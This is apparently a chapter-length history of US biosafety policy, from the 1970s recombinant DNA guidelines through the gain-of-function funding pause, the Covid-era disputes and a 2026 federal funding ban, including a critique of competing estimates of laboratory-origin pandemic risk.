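Nobody knew h, but Singer said a typical accident might release a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria (n), and the EK2 standard limited the chance that each would survive (s) to 1 in 100 million. A spill of 1,000 bacteria would therefore leave a survivor about once in 100,000 accidents, whatever h was. Biologists could agree to reduce n and s even if they disagreed about h by a factor of a million.

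The recommendations still relied on guesses about which experiments needed which level of containment. Singer told Congress in March 1977 that they rested on "judgment and consensus" because knowledge was insufficient (House Committee on Science and Technology, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, 1977).

### Ford's part in the decision

NIH could bind only its own laboratories and the people it paid. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls that in May 1976 his agency urged David Mathews, the health secretary, to ask the president for a committee that would coordinate all the federal agencies involved. Mathews agreed, but the White House did not respond, and NIH issued the guidelines anyway.

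On July 22 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to Ford asking him to extend the rules to all federal and private research. The same day, Kennedy (1976) wrote to congratulate Fredrickson on a "thorough and statesmanlike job." City councils were also taking an interest, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had just halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied it.

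James Cannon, Ford's domestic policy aide, sent him a one-page memo on the matter on September 18. Cannon said that NIH had published rules, that Mathews proposed an interagency committee, and that the two senators worried about research the rules did not cover. He recommended that Ford sign a memorandum to the agencies and a letter to each senator. OSTP was one of several offices that cleared the papers, but it did not write the memo. On September 21, James Connor, the White House staff secretary, recorded in a note that Ford had signed everything. The note and memo are filed together as *Guidelines for Conducting Genetic Research* (Connor, 1976).

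Neither the memo nor Ford's directive gave any odds. Ford (1976), in *Memorandum for the Heads of Departments and Agencies*, wrote of "possibly dangerous organisms" and "research of great potential benefit," and said that the rules were designed to protect workers and the environment "with a wide margin of safety." That phrase was stronger than the evidence, because nobody knew the size of the hazard and so nobody could say how wide the margin was. Singer, who knew the rules as well as anyone, described them as protection against "an unlikely, uncertain, yet unacceptable event."

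Ford had less need for odds than in March, when Mathews brought him the swine flu proposal, because scientists had already accepted the rules and the committee cost almost nothing. He accepted NIH's judgment along with its rules, but Cannon had not told him that critics objected to letting NIH both fund the research and police it.

### What the committee found

Fredrickson chaired the new committee, which had about 25 member agencies and first met on November 4, 1976. The agencies that sponsored research quickly adopted NIH's rules for their own projects. In *An Overview of the Role of NIH and Other Federal Agencies*, Fredrickson (1977) told a National Academy forum that these agencies probably accounted for at least 90% of the work in the country.

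The committee's lawyers then looked for a law that would cover the rest:

- The workplace safety law gave inspectors limited access to many laboratories and left out the self-employed.
- The Toxic Substances Control Act exempted small quantities of chemicals used in research.
- Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act applied only to organisms that cause communicable human disease, so the government would have had to assume the very thing in dispute.

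They concluded that no existing law or combination of laws would clearly cover all the research. In March 1977 the committee asked Joseph Califano, Jimmy Carter's health secretary, for a new law. Fredrickson's *Summary Statement* to a Senate subcommittee on April 6 explained that the proposed law would require researchers to register their projects and the government to license laboratories (Fredrickson, 1977). NIH did not want to enforce the law itself. Fredrickson told the forum that an agency that had helped set the standards should not also inspect laboratories and punish violations.

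### Testing the fear

By then, specialists in infectious disease were telling the biologists that K-12 was unlikely to cause an epidemic. A germ needs many traits to cause disease, including the ability to settle in the body, resist its defenses and spread, and K-12 had lost several of them during decades in the laboratory. British researchers had swallowed large doses of it in 1975, and it disappeared from their intestines within days. Other researchers had modified K-12 with genes that help related bacteria cause disease, and it still did not behave like a pathogen.

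Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built chi-1776, which NIH certified in December 1976 as the first EK2 strain. He disabled it in several ways. It could not make its cell wall without a chemical that the intestine hardly supplies, it could not copy its DNA properly without another chemical, and bile killed it. Curtiss had been among the more cautious scientists, but in April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson arguing for easing the rules.

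In June NIH convened about 50 specialists in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence. The chairman reported unanimous agreement that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. Some participants complained that his summary left out whether K-12 might transfer its plasmids to hardier bacteria before it died. Known transfer rates were low, but the experts had not ruled out that possibility.

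Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, designed a more direct test. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and does not appear to infect people. They spliced its complete DNA into plasmids, put the plasmids into weakened K-12, and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. If the bacteria released working virus, the mice would develop antibodies to it.

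The rules delayed this test of the danger they were meant to guard against. The experiment needed a P4 laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and in May 1977 opponents sued to block it. A federal court refused to stop it in March 1978, finding that NIH had "taken a hard look" at the consequences. The results, published in March 1979, showed that none of the mice given bacteria carrying the plasmids became infected. A bacterial virus carrying two linked copies of the polyoma DNA did infect some mice when injected, though far less readily than polyoma itself.

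Critics thought the second result mattered more because it showed that splicing could give a virus a new way into an animal. Most biologists replied that the new route was much less efficient than the natural one, so cloning a virus this way was safer than growing it. The experiment supports their view for polyoma, but it could not rule out a different result with another virus, and it tested only one host, K-12.

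### Why Congress passed nothing

Senator Dale Bumpers introduced the first bill in February 1977, and eleven more followed in that Congress. Kennedy introduced the administration's version on April 1 and then rewrote it. According to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, the Senate bill would have created an eleven-member national commission, with six members from outside biology.

Scientists who had asked for national rules now organized against the bills. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 participants in the 1977 Gordon Conference, the annual meeting at which biologists had first raised the alarm, signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill. Their opponents could say that researchers had turned against regulation once someone else might impose it, but the evidence had also changed since 1974, as the scientists pointed out. Curtiss's letter and the Falmouth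 meeting both came that spring and summer.

In September Kennedy put off action on his bill. He cited new work by Stanley Cohen of Stanford showing that E. coli could cut and join foreign DNA inside its own cells. This suggested that many of the feared gene combinations might already have occurred in nature. The House bill stalled too, partly because of animosity between a committee chairman and the head of the subcommittee handling the bill, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

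Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the subcommittee, gave a different account of the trouble in *The Recombinant DNA Act*. He wrote that everyone had agreed to use NIH's safety standards, and that the fight was over administration, above all whether cities and states could set stricter rules. Universities lobbied for a federal law that would override local ones, and environmental groups opposed it. In early 1978 Zimmerman helped draft a simpler bill that would have applied NIH's safety sections to everyone for two years, with a $5,000 fine for violations. Fredrickson called it "the most promising solution yet proposed," but it never became law either.

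The science adviser's office had little influence on any of this. Fredrickson's history does not mention Frank Press, and it credits the administration's proposals to the interagency committee and Califano's department. Press, who had raised carbon dioxide directly with Carter that July, apparently left gene splicing to NIH.

### Loosening the rules

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revising within six months. He concluded that the scientists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, and that NIH had published them without any procedure for changing them. The guidelines were to be reviewed at least once a year, but each change now needed notices, hearings and an environmental assessment. The advisory committee proposed a new version in September 1977, and Fredrickson held a hearing that December. Califano's staff held another in September 1978. Fredrickson wrote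 that the guidelines were "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

The revised rules took effect on January 2, 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others, gave universities more responsibility and included a procedure for further changes. Califano also moved the power to appoint committee members from NIH's director to himself and added more members from outside science. Fredrickson accepted the outsiders with reservations but later thought they had made the politics easier, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The rules soon loosened further, and nearly 90% of experiments had become exempt, according to a National Academies account from the 1980s.

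In the same account, a scientist named Rich estimated that researchers had done between 100,000 and a million experiments without "a sniffle." This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. When N trials produce no accident, a standard rule of thumb puts the accident rate below about 3 ÷ N with 95% confidence, which here means below 1 in 33,000, or 1 in 330,000 if the larger count is right. Even the lower limit would allow about three accidents in the next million experiments, which would be far too many if one could start an epidemic. The experiments were also done under rules that excluded the most dangerous kinds.

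Regulators could relax the rules with more confidence because they also understood why K-12 was harmless. The lack of illness might have been due to good containment, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. Later experience was a better test, because researchers did far more experiments with much less containment and no new epidemic germ came out of them.

### Splicing Life

By 1980 the public argument had moved from accidents to deliberately altering people. That July, Jewish, Catholic and Protestant associations wrote to Carter that no government body was dealing with the basic ethical questions. A presidential commission on medical ethics took up the subject "at the urging of the President's Science Advisor," still Press at the time. Its staff director, Alexander Capron, had been one of the lawyers at Asilomar.

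The President's Commission sent *Splicing Life* to Reagan in November 1982. The commission found that the churches had been right about 1980, when the interagency committee set up under Ford "was not offering any continuing leadership." It thought fears of remade human beings were exaggerated but wanted close scrutiny of any change that children would inherit. On laboratory safety, it observed that nobody had definitive proof of danger or of safety, so the outcome had depended on which side had to prove its case. That burden had shifted from researchers in 1976 to opponents by 1982.

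The commission also recommended moving oversight out of NIH, to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest. The government instead kept the NIH committee and gave it human gene therapy to review as well.

### The 1986 framework

NIH's rules dealt with laboratories, but by the early 1980s companies and universities wanted to test altered organisms outdoors. In 1983 the NIH committee approved a plan by University of California scientists to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology, sued. A federal judge stopped the test in 1984 because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects.

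OSTP then led a cabinet working group to decide which agency would regulate what, which it had not done in 1977. Reagan signed the result, the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, in June 1986. It proposed no new law. The Food and Drug Administration would handle drugs and foods, the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and many microbes, and the Agriculture Department plants and animal vaccines. Each would judge a product mainly by its characteristics and use, whether or not gene splicing had produced it. TIME reported that the main aim was to reduce costly overlap between agencies, and that Rifkin promised to sue again.

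Fredrickson's committee had concluded nine years earlier that existing law was not enough to govern research, but Fredrickson had said even then that existing powers clearly covered many commercial uses. By 1986 the fear of laboratory accidents had faded, and most of the controversy concerned products. The framework settled who was in charge without waiting for Congress, but it tied new techniques to old statutes. The Agriculture Department's authority came from its power over plant pests, and in the 2010s it decided that dozens of gene-edited crops fell outside its rules because their makers had used no DNA from a pest.

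### Judging the arrangement

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, offers a favorable verdict in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He estimates that the caution cost the field two or three years at most and calls it a prudent response to what scientists knew in 1975. He credits open meetings, a large published record and the threat of losing grants. Berg, asked in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking up, said, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*

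The threat to grants did work, though the rules sometimes made research less safe. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was less safe. Cloning human genes was harder still. In 1978 a Harvard team hoping to clone human insulin took its experiment to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site, and failed there. Genentech, a new company, cloned it first using synthetic DNA, which faced looser requirements.

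The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected from the start that an agency could not properly regulate research it was paying for. The simplest version of his charge, that scientists would write soft rules for themselves, does not fit the 1976 rules, which were stricter than Asilomar's and, in hindsight, stricter than the danger required. Self-interest is easier to see in 1980 and 1981, when some of Asilomar's own organizers proposed making the rules voluntary and abolishing the committee. Fredrickson refused. The organizers may have been right about the science, but nobody outside the field had the authority to check. Walters himself thinks there are good theoretical grounds for separating oversight from funding.

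Private laboratories remained a gap in the rules' coverage. The National Library of Medicine says that federal agencies compelled them to follow the rules, but Walters describes companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitting proposals voluntarily in 1980. The companies had good reason to comply because they feared lawsuits and a new law. The gap did little damage because the government funded about nine-tenths of the research and the experiments turned out to be safe, neither of which had much to do with the design of the rules.

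The decision to leave out weapons looks worse. Peterson (2010) notes in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that the fear of deliberate misuse was fading by the early 1970s because the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972, then secretly expanded its weapons program and used the new genetics to make germs that resisted antibiotics. Rules for American grantees could not have prevented that, but the omission left the government without a settled way to judge research that might help a weapon maker or that deliberately strengthened a germ. That problem led to the 2014 funding pause.

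### Fifty years later

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organizers, among them the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy, invited ethicists, security specialists and social scientists as well as biologists. The agenda included biological weapons, artificial intelligence and organisms meant to live outside containment. Campos has stressed how much the 1975 organizers deliberately excluded. Other historians have drawn attention to money. The 1973 experiment that put frog genes into bacteria frightened some biologists, but it also persuaded others that bacteria could manufacture valuable proteins. Berg, who died in 2023, came to think that a meeting like his would be much harder to hold now that so many biologists had commercial interests.

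Participants also discussed mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which might escape the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists had urged that nobody create them unless strong evidence showed they were safe. Like Berg's group, they warned about their own field before any harm had occurred, probably at least a decade before anyone could build such a cell. But they did not propose letting the work proceed under graded containment, because they doubted that any physical or biological barrier would be reliable enough.

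## Pausing research while the risk is assessed: gain-of-function, 2011 to 2026

The rules that grew out of Asilomar covered laboratory accidents but not weapons. In late 2011 the government found that it had no general policy for experiments that might create a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Three years later the White House paused funding for some of these experiments while experts assessed the danger. Officials expected the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted more than three. The Biden administration rewrote the rules in 2024, and in July 2026 the Trump administration replaced case-by-case review of the most dangerous work with a ban on federal funding for it.

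Biologists use "gain-of-function" for any change that gives an organism new or stronger properties, and most such changes are harmless. The dispute was about the small share of experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. People kept using the broad term for these experiments, and that later caused a good deal of trouble.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The two teams wanted to know whether the virus could naturally become contagious among people.

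Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on research that others could misuse, to review the two papers before publication. The board could not block them, but it recommended that the journals leave out details that might help someone make a weapon. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that *Science* and *Nature* had no precedent to follow, because nobody had withheld results from publicly funded research after submission. In March 2012 the board reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

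Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had agreed in January to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year. The government used the time to write rules. The board had proposed a review system in June 2007, but no policy followed until the bird flu papers "forced the issue almost 5 years later," according to *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*. The system the government adopted in March 2012 covered 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins.

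In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had helped fund the experiments, added a stricter review for H5N1 research proposals. Each proposal had to meet seven conditions and win approval from a panel above the funding agency. One condition was that the altered virus could arise in nature. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and thinks it the most important of the seven. A virus that would never arise in nature could start a pandemic only by escaping the laboratory that made it, so studying it adds a danger without helping anyone prepare for a pandemic.

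### The accidents of 2014

In the summer of 2014 government laboratories made a series of mistakes. Workers shipped live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead. Staff at NIH found vials of smallpox virus that should have been destroyed or moved 35 years earlier. At CDC, scientists contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1. None of these incidents involved altered viruses, but CDC regulates other laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and its director said its failures might point to carelessness among scientists who regularly worked with such germs.

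Scientists disagreed about whether to pause the research. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to stop creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had made a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was safe and essential and that its risks and benefits were hard to assess accurately.

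The matter reached two of Barack Obama's senior advisers: John Holdren, the science adviser, and Lisa Monaco, who advised him on homeland security and counterterrorism. The National Academies cite a memo they wrote on laboratory safety, dated August 18, 2014. On October 17, OSTP and HHS announced the funding pause. The published plan (U.S. Government, 2014) listed the holders of their posts among those who would receive the reviewers' recommendations. No published document shows Obama choosing among options or receiving an estimate of the odds. Holdren or Monaco may well have told him, but the public announcement came from their level rather than his.

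### What the pause stopped

The pause covered new federal funding for work on influenza viruses, or on the coronaviruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS, that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make them more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. The government required contractors to stop work already under way, but only asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. Disease surveillance, tests of natural viruses and computer modeling could continue. An agency head could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security."

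The pause affected few projects. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, counted letters to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the NIH institute that funded most of this work, had awarded 1,008 grants the year before. Shea thought the precedent mattered more than the number of projects affected, because the government rarely halted funding for a whole type of research and had not done so over fears of biological weapons since 2001.

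Officials asked the reviewers to weigh the risks and benefits of the research, compare it with safer ways of answering the same questions, and propose methods for judging individual experiments. Three bodies did the work:

- NSABB wrote the recommendations.
- The National Academies held public symposia in December 2014 and March 2016.
- Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, carried out a risk and benefit study.

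The plan allowed six months for the reviews and three for writing a policy. It set no automatic end date for the pause, so every delay in writing the policy prolonged the pause. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, the scheduled cuts went ahead unless the parties voted to change them.

### Two estimates of the same danger

The two sides also calculated the odds that a laboratory infection would cause a pandemic, and their estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, of a health security center in Baltimore, supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied the yearly chance that someone in a laboratory catches the altered virus by the chance that the infection then spreads around the world.

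They estimated the chance of infection from U.S. records of laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The records showed four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of how flu spreads gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would escape control. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of a pandemic between 0.01% and 0.12% for each laboratory, or between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 800.

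They then estimated the deaths, assuming that the new virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion, as past flu pandemics had, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. That makes 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The paper gives the lower figure as 2 million, apparently by mistake, because its lowest estimate of expected deaths, 2,000 per laboratory-year, follows only from 17 million. Its highest estimate is 1.4 million per laboratory-year. Under the expected-loss rule, even the lowest estimate means that each laboratory's research would have to save about 2,000 lives a year to be worth doing.

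Fouchier answered in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He used the same records and the same range for spread, but reduced the estimate in several steps to account for conditions in his own laboratory, where ten people had access.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an infection, from past records | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 7,000 |
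| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | No reduction | ÷ 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | No reduction | ÷ 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | No reduction | ÷ 5 |
| **Yearly chance of an infection** | **1 in 500** | **Below 1 in 1 million** |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% |
| Vaccinated and treated patients release less virus | No reduction | ÷ 100 |
| Quarantine of exposed staff | No reduction | ÷ 100 |
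| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No reduction | ÷ 2 |
| **Yearly chance of an infection that spreads** | **1 in 10,000 to 1 in 800** | **Below 1 in 33 billion** |

Fouchier called the result negligible, noting that the earth is only about 5 billion years old. He also noted that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years over the previous century and concluded that the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory.

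### Which assumptions matter

Fouchier's starting figure accounts for about a fourteenfold difference. His best point was that none of the infections in the records involved a virus, because laboratories handle viruses and bacteria differently. But with no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the rule of thumb used earlier for gene-splicing accidents puts the yearly rate below 3 ÷ 2,044, or about 1 in 680, which is hardly lower than the 1 in 500 he was disputing. He reached a lower figure by counting people instead of laboratories, and many of the people with access may rarely have worked in the laboratories. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred the record of NIAID's own laboratories, which had about one infection for every 100 years of full-time work.

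The safety measures account for another factor of about 140, and the reductions in spread account for a factor of 20,000. Fouchier called his numbers conservative but admitted that nobody had measured how well the individual measures worked. Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015) calls the tenfold reduction for equipment and training arbitrary and finds no data behind the hundredfold reduction for quarantine. Based on clinical studies, Lipsitch and Inglesby thought vaccination and drugs would make a patient 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protection twice, since many workers in the original records had also been vaccinated or treated promptly.

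The larger problem is that the safeguards behind Fouchier's reductions do not fail independently. Drugs and quarantine help only if someone notices the exposure. In the 2014 accidents, staff sent live samples out of secure laboratories because they thought the samples were harmless, and the people who received them had no reason to take precautions. If a mistake of this kind infected someone outside the laboratory once in a million years (an invented figure), and the infection had only a 5% chance of spreading, the risk from that route alone would be more than 1,600 times Fouchier's figure for the total risk. His calculation may be a fair estimate of the risk from one kind of accident, but it can't be an estimate of the total.

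Lipsitch and Inglesby probably overstated the danger for a laboratory like his, and they acknowledged reasons why their numbers might be too high or too low. A compromise could start at 1 in 680 a year and allow a tenfold reduction for equipment and training, threefold for vaccination, sevenfold for less infectious patients and none for quarantine. The yearly chance of a pandemic would then be between about 1 in 3 million and 1 in 240,000. With the same death tolls as before, the expected loss would be between 6 and about 7,000 deaths a year. The dispute would be much smaller, but a president still could not tell whether the research was worth doing.

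Lipsitch and Inglesby also disagreed with Fouchier about whether a virus adapted to ferrets would be dangerous to people. Fouchier thought it would probably spread less well among humans and kill fewer of them, but that ferrets were still useful for learning how viruses spread through the air, as long as scientists checked the results before applying them to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that doubts about the danger to people also weakened the case for the experiments, which were supposed to show which natural viruses threatened people. If three in four of the altered viruses were mild in humans, for example, the risk would fall by three-quarters, but health officials who relied on the results would focus on the wrong viruses most of the time.

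None of the three was neutral. Fouchier did this research with American and European funding, and the other two had publicly opposed experiments that make bird flu more contagious.

### The commissioned study

Gryphon delivered its study in April 2016. It did not try to decide between the two estimates, because laboratories kept too few records of accidents and human error to support a firm figure. It mainly compared altered viruses with the natural ones that laboratories already handled. If a is the chance of an accidental infection, s the chance that it spreads and d the number of deaths if it does, the expected deaths are a × s × d. If the altered virus has values s′ and d′, and the laboratory is equally careful with both, the ratio of the two risks is

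(a × s′ × d′) ÷ (a × s × d) = (s′ × d′) ÷ (s × d)

Gryphon compared the risk of handling modified viruses with the risk of handling natural ones, so the accident rate, which Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier had argued about most, cancels out. Gryphon found that most of the work it examined added little risk. A few kinds of change could add a great deal, mostly ones that helped a virus spread or evade existing immunity.

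Comparing altered viruses with natural ones was a sensible way to find the experiments that needed the most scrutiny. But a ratio cannot show whether any of the work is safe enough. An altered virus ten times as dangerous as a natural one could cause ten expected deaths in a million years or ten thousand in one year. The study therefore left the officials who had commissioned it to decide how much risk was acceptable.

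NSABB reported a month later that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, namely work expected to produce a pathogen that was both highly contagious and highly virulent. It defined this subset by what the experiment might create, not by a list of pathogens. Some researchers objected that nobody can know an experiment's result beforehand. Epstein answers that the government has to anticipate the result, because a review that waits for it comes too late.

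### Four reviews in seven years

OSTP published its guidance on January 9, 2017, eleven days before Obama left office. The guidance broadly followed the board's definition and added a requirement that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. It also exempted surveillance and vaccine work, although the board had wanted officials to review that work too if it produced a dangerous enough pathogen. OSTP could only recommend the guidance to departments because it had no legal power to impose it. HHS issued its own version that December and lifted its part of the pause, 38 months into a process that officials had meant to finish in under 12.

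Under the new system, HHS reviewed only four projects between 2018 and 2024. It approved two that the pause had frozen, after changes to make them safer and more useful, funded only the less risky parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. Epstein reports that people who had helped write the policy were quite surprised that there were so few. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

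The funding agency decided which proposals to send for review, so a project could go unreviewed if the agency's staff read the rules narrowly. The reviews took place largely out of public view. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked the government to publish each review in advance and to require approval from a high-level official. Their paper came out on January 22, 2020, as a new coronavirus was spreading from Wuhan, China.

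### Covid-19 and who could be trusted

The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied and altered bat coronaviruses, partly with NIH money. Many virologists think that the virus that causes Covid-19 jumped from an animal to people at a Wuhan market, while others suspect that it came from the institute. Epstein, writing in 2025, found no definitive evidence either way. NIH has said that the viruses in the project it funded were too different genetically to have become the Covid virus.

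Officials at NIH had decided that the project fell outside the 2014 pause and later outside the 2017 review. As a safeguard, they required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Nobody outside the agency normally saw decisions like this, but after 2020 this one became a national controversy.

At a Senate hearing on July 20, 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director since 1984, insisted that it had not. Epstein attributes this part of the dispute to their different definitions of the term. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required the special review. Epstein thinks some of the Wuhan research met Paul's definition, but that NIH was entitled to judge that it did not meet Fauci's.

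Fauci's position made the quarrel worse. He was the government's best-known adviser on the pandemic, and his institute was the main funder of the research that some people blamed for it. This overlap was useful under the old system, because the officials who knew the work best also judged its risks. But once a laboratory origin seemed possible, Fauci's critics could treat everything he said about the origin as a defense of his own decisions. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had made the same objection to NIH's role in gene splicing in the 1970s, but by 1980 the experiments looked safe and few people cared. Nobody could settle the question of Covid's origin in the same way, so the suspicion remained.

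Later changes took decisions away from the agencies that funded the research. In December 2022 Congress gave OSTP the power to issue a binding policy for all federally funded research of this kind. In March 2023 a reconvened NSABB recommended that the government widen its definition of this research and end the exemption for surveillance and vaccine studies. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that some researchers called for an independent agency to make the decisions, while others feared rules that would stifle useful work without making anyone safer.

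### A policy that was replaced a day early

On May 6, 2024, OSTP released a policy that merged the existing rules. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the pandemic and concern about the Wuhan research prompted the change. The new policy covered pathogens likely to cause moderate as well as severe disease and ended the exemptions. It also required funding agencies to let law enforcement and intelligence agencies contribute information to reviews.

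Lipsitch, who had criticized the government's rules for years, gave the policy an A minus. He thought it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn little about the projects under review. In a New York Times article summarized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, supporters called it the "clearest set of rules in the world for this kind of science." They wanted Congress to extend it to private research. They also wanted rules for computational tools, including AI, that could help someone design a dangerous microbe. Epstein objected mainly that OSTP had dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. Without it, he argued, a scientist could defend almost any experiment by saying the knowledge might someday be useful.

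The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, were with him in the Oval Office. Kennedy had written a book attacking Fauci, and Bhattacharya had clashed with Fauci over pandemic lockdowns. Obama's pause had come from his advisers, but Trump ordered this one himself, and the advisers with him distrusted the officials who had run the earlier system.

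The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that the order left unclear which rules applied in the meantime. In July 2025 NIH suspended funding for 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease, so the suspension went well beyond the viruses that the debate was originally about.

The suspicion continued after the advisers changed. According to Reason (2025), Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of this research, called the order a "major step." Others were disappointed that it did not ban funding immediately, as an earlier draft reportedly would have. They also objected to Trump's choice of Jeffery Taubenberger to lead NIAID, because Taubenberger had long supported gain-of-function research.

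### The 2026 ban

The 120 days ran out on September 2, 2025. The new policy is dated July 20, 2026, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives July 28 as its public release date. That was 449 days after the order and almost eleven months after the deadline. The suspension remained in force throughout, so the delay again held up researchers' work.

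The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research on a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
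- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent

The ban applies only if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences," which include a surge in hospital admissions or losses in farm trade. It covers all pathogens, not only those on a list, as well as mirror organisms, the hypothetical cells that 38 scientists warned about in 2024. Purely computational work remains legal unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. But OSTP is to convene a group to monitor how AI and biology are coming together. The ban does not cover private research because the government would need new legal authority to stop it.

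A single independent body will review projects that might fall under the ban. It includes specialists in security and law enforcement as well as biology, and its members must have no conflicts of interest. Agencies must send it the researchers' written statements about their proposals, with copies to the budget office. The body can audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers report no danger. The White House gives final approval to every agency's plan for carrying out the policy. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

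The review body had to exist by mid-October 2026. Agencies' guidance was due by mid-November (120 days) according to one passage and by mid-January 2027 (180 days) according to another. The earlier suspension stays in force until both the guidance and the review body are in place.

### Supporters and critics

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Supporters argue that some experiments are not worth their risks under any safeguards, and that taxpayers should not pay for them. The record of the 2017 system gives them some support, since it reviewed four projects in seven years and may have missed many others. A ban with audits also leaves less to the discretion of the people who want the work done.

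The American Society for Microbiology said the broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats." Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful studies. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on" all infectious disease research. The administration replies that it still allows vaccines, treatments and international collaboration.

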